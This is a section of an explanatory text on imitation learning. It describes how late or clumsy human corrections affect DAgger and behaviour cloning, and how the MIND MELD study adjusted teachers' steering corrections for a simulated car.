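### Late and clumsy corrections

The classical bounds assume that the expert's labels are correct, but people correct too late, too early, too much or too little. In Zhu and colleagues' humanoid simulation, runs failed about three times as often after training on late takeovers as after training on prompt ones.

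In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues compared cloning and DAgger using real teachers. Each of 42 people taught a simulated car to drive to an orange ball without hitting obstacles, giving the same number of demonstrations with each method. For DAgger, the car drove itself while they turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. The study's figures imply that the DAgger car reached the ball about 1.2 times as often as the cloned one, a much smaller advantage than the 100-to-1 difference in the classical bounds. The DAgger car also finished closer to the ball on average, but people didn't find it significantly less work to teach or trust it significantly more.

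Schrum and colleagues then tried a system, MIND MELD, that adjusts a teacher's corrections before the car learns from them. They first had 76 other people steer along with prerecorded drives for which software had calculated the best steering. A neural network learned from these data how people's steering differs from the ideal. Each new teacher steered along with the same drives so that the system could estimate her tendencies, such as reacting late or turning too far, and adjust for them.

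With these adjustments, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with cloning. Teachers also reported a lower workload, although they were doing the same thing as with DAgger. The adjustments tended to help more when the teacher was slower to react (a correlation of 0.36). The comparison doesn't count the time teachers spent on calibration drives, which they could have used to give the other methods more demonstrations.

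MIND MELD also needs calibration tasks with a known right answer. This is reasonable for avoiding obstacles but harder to arrange when the right action depends on the person's preferences. If the calculated ideal were a sharp turn and the person preferred gentle ones, the system would treat that preference as a steering error and remove it.
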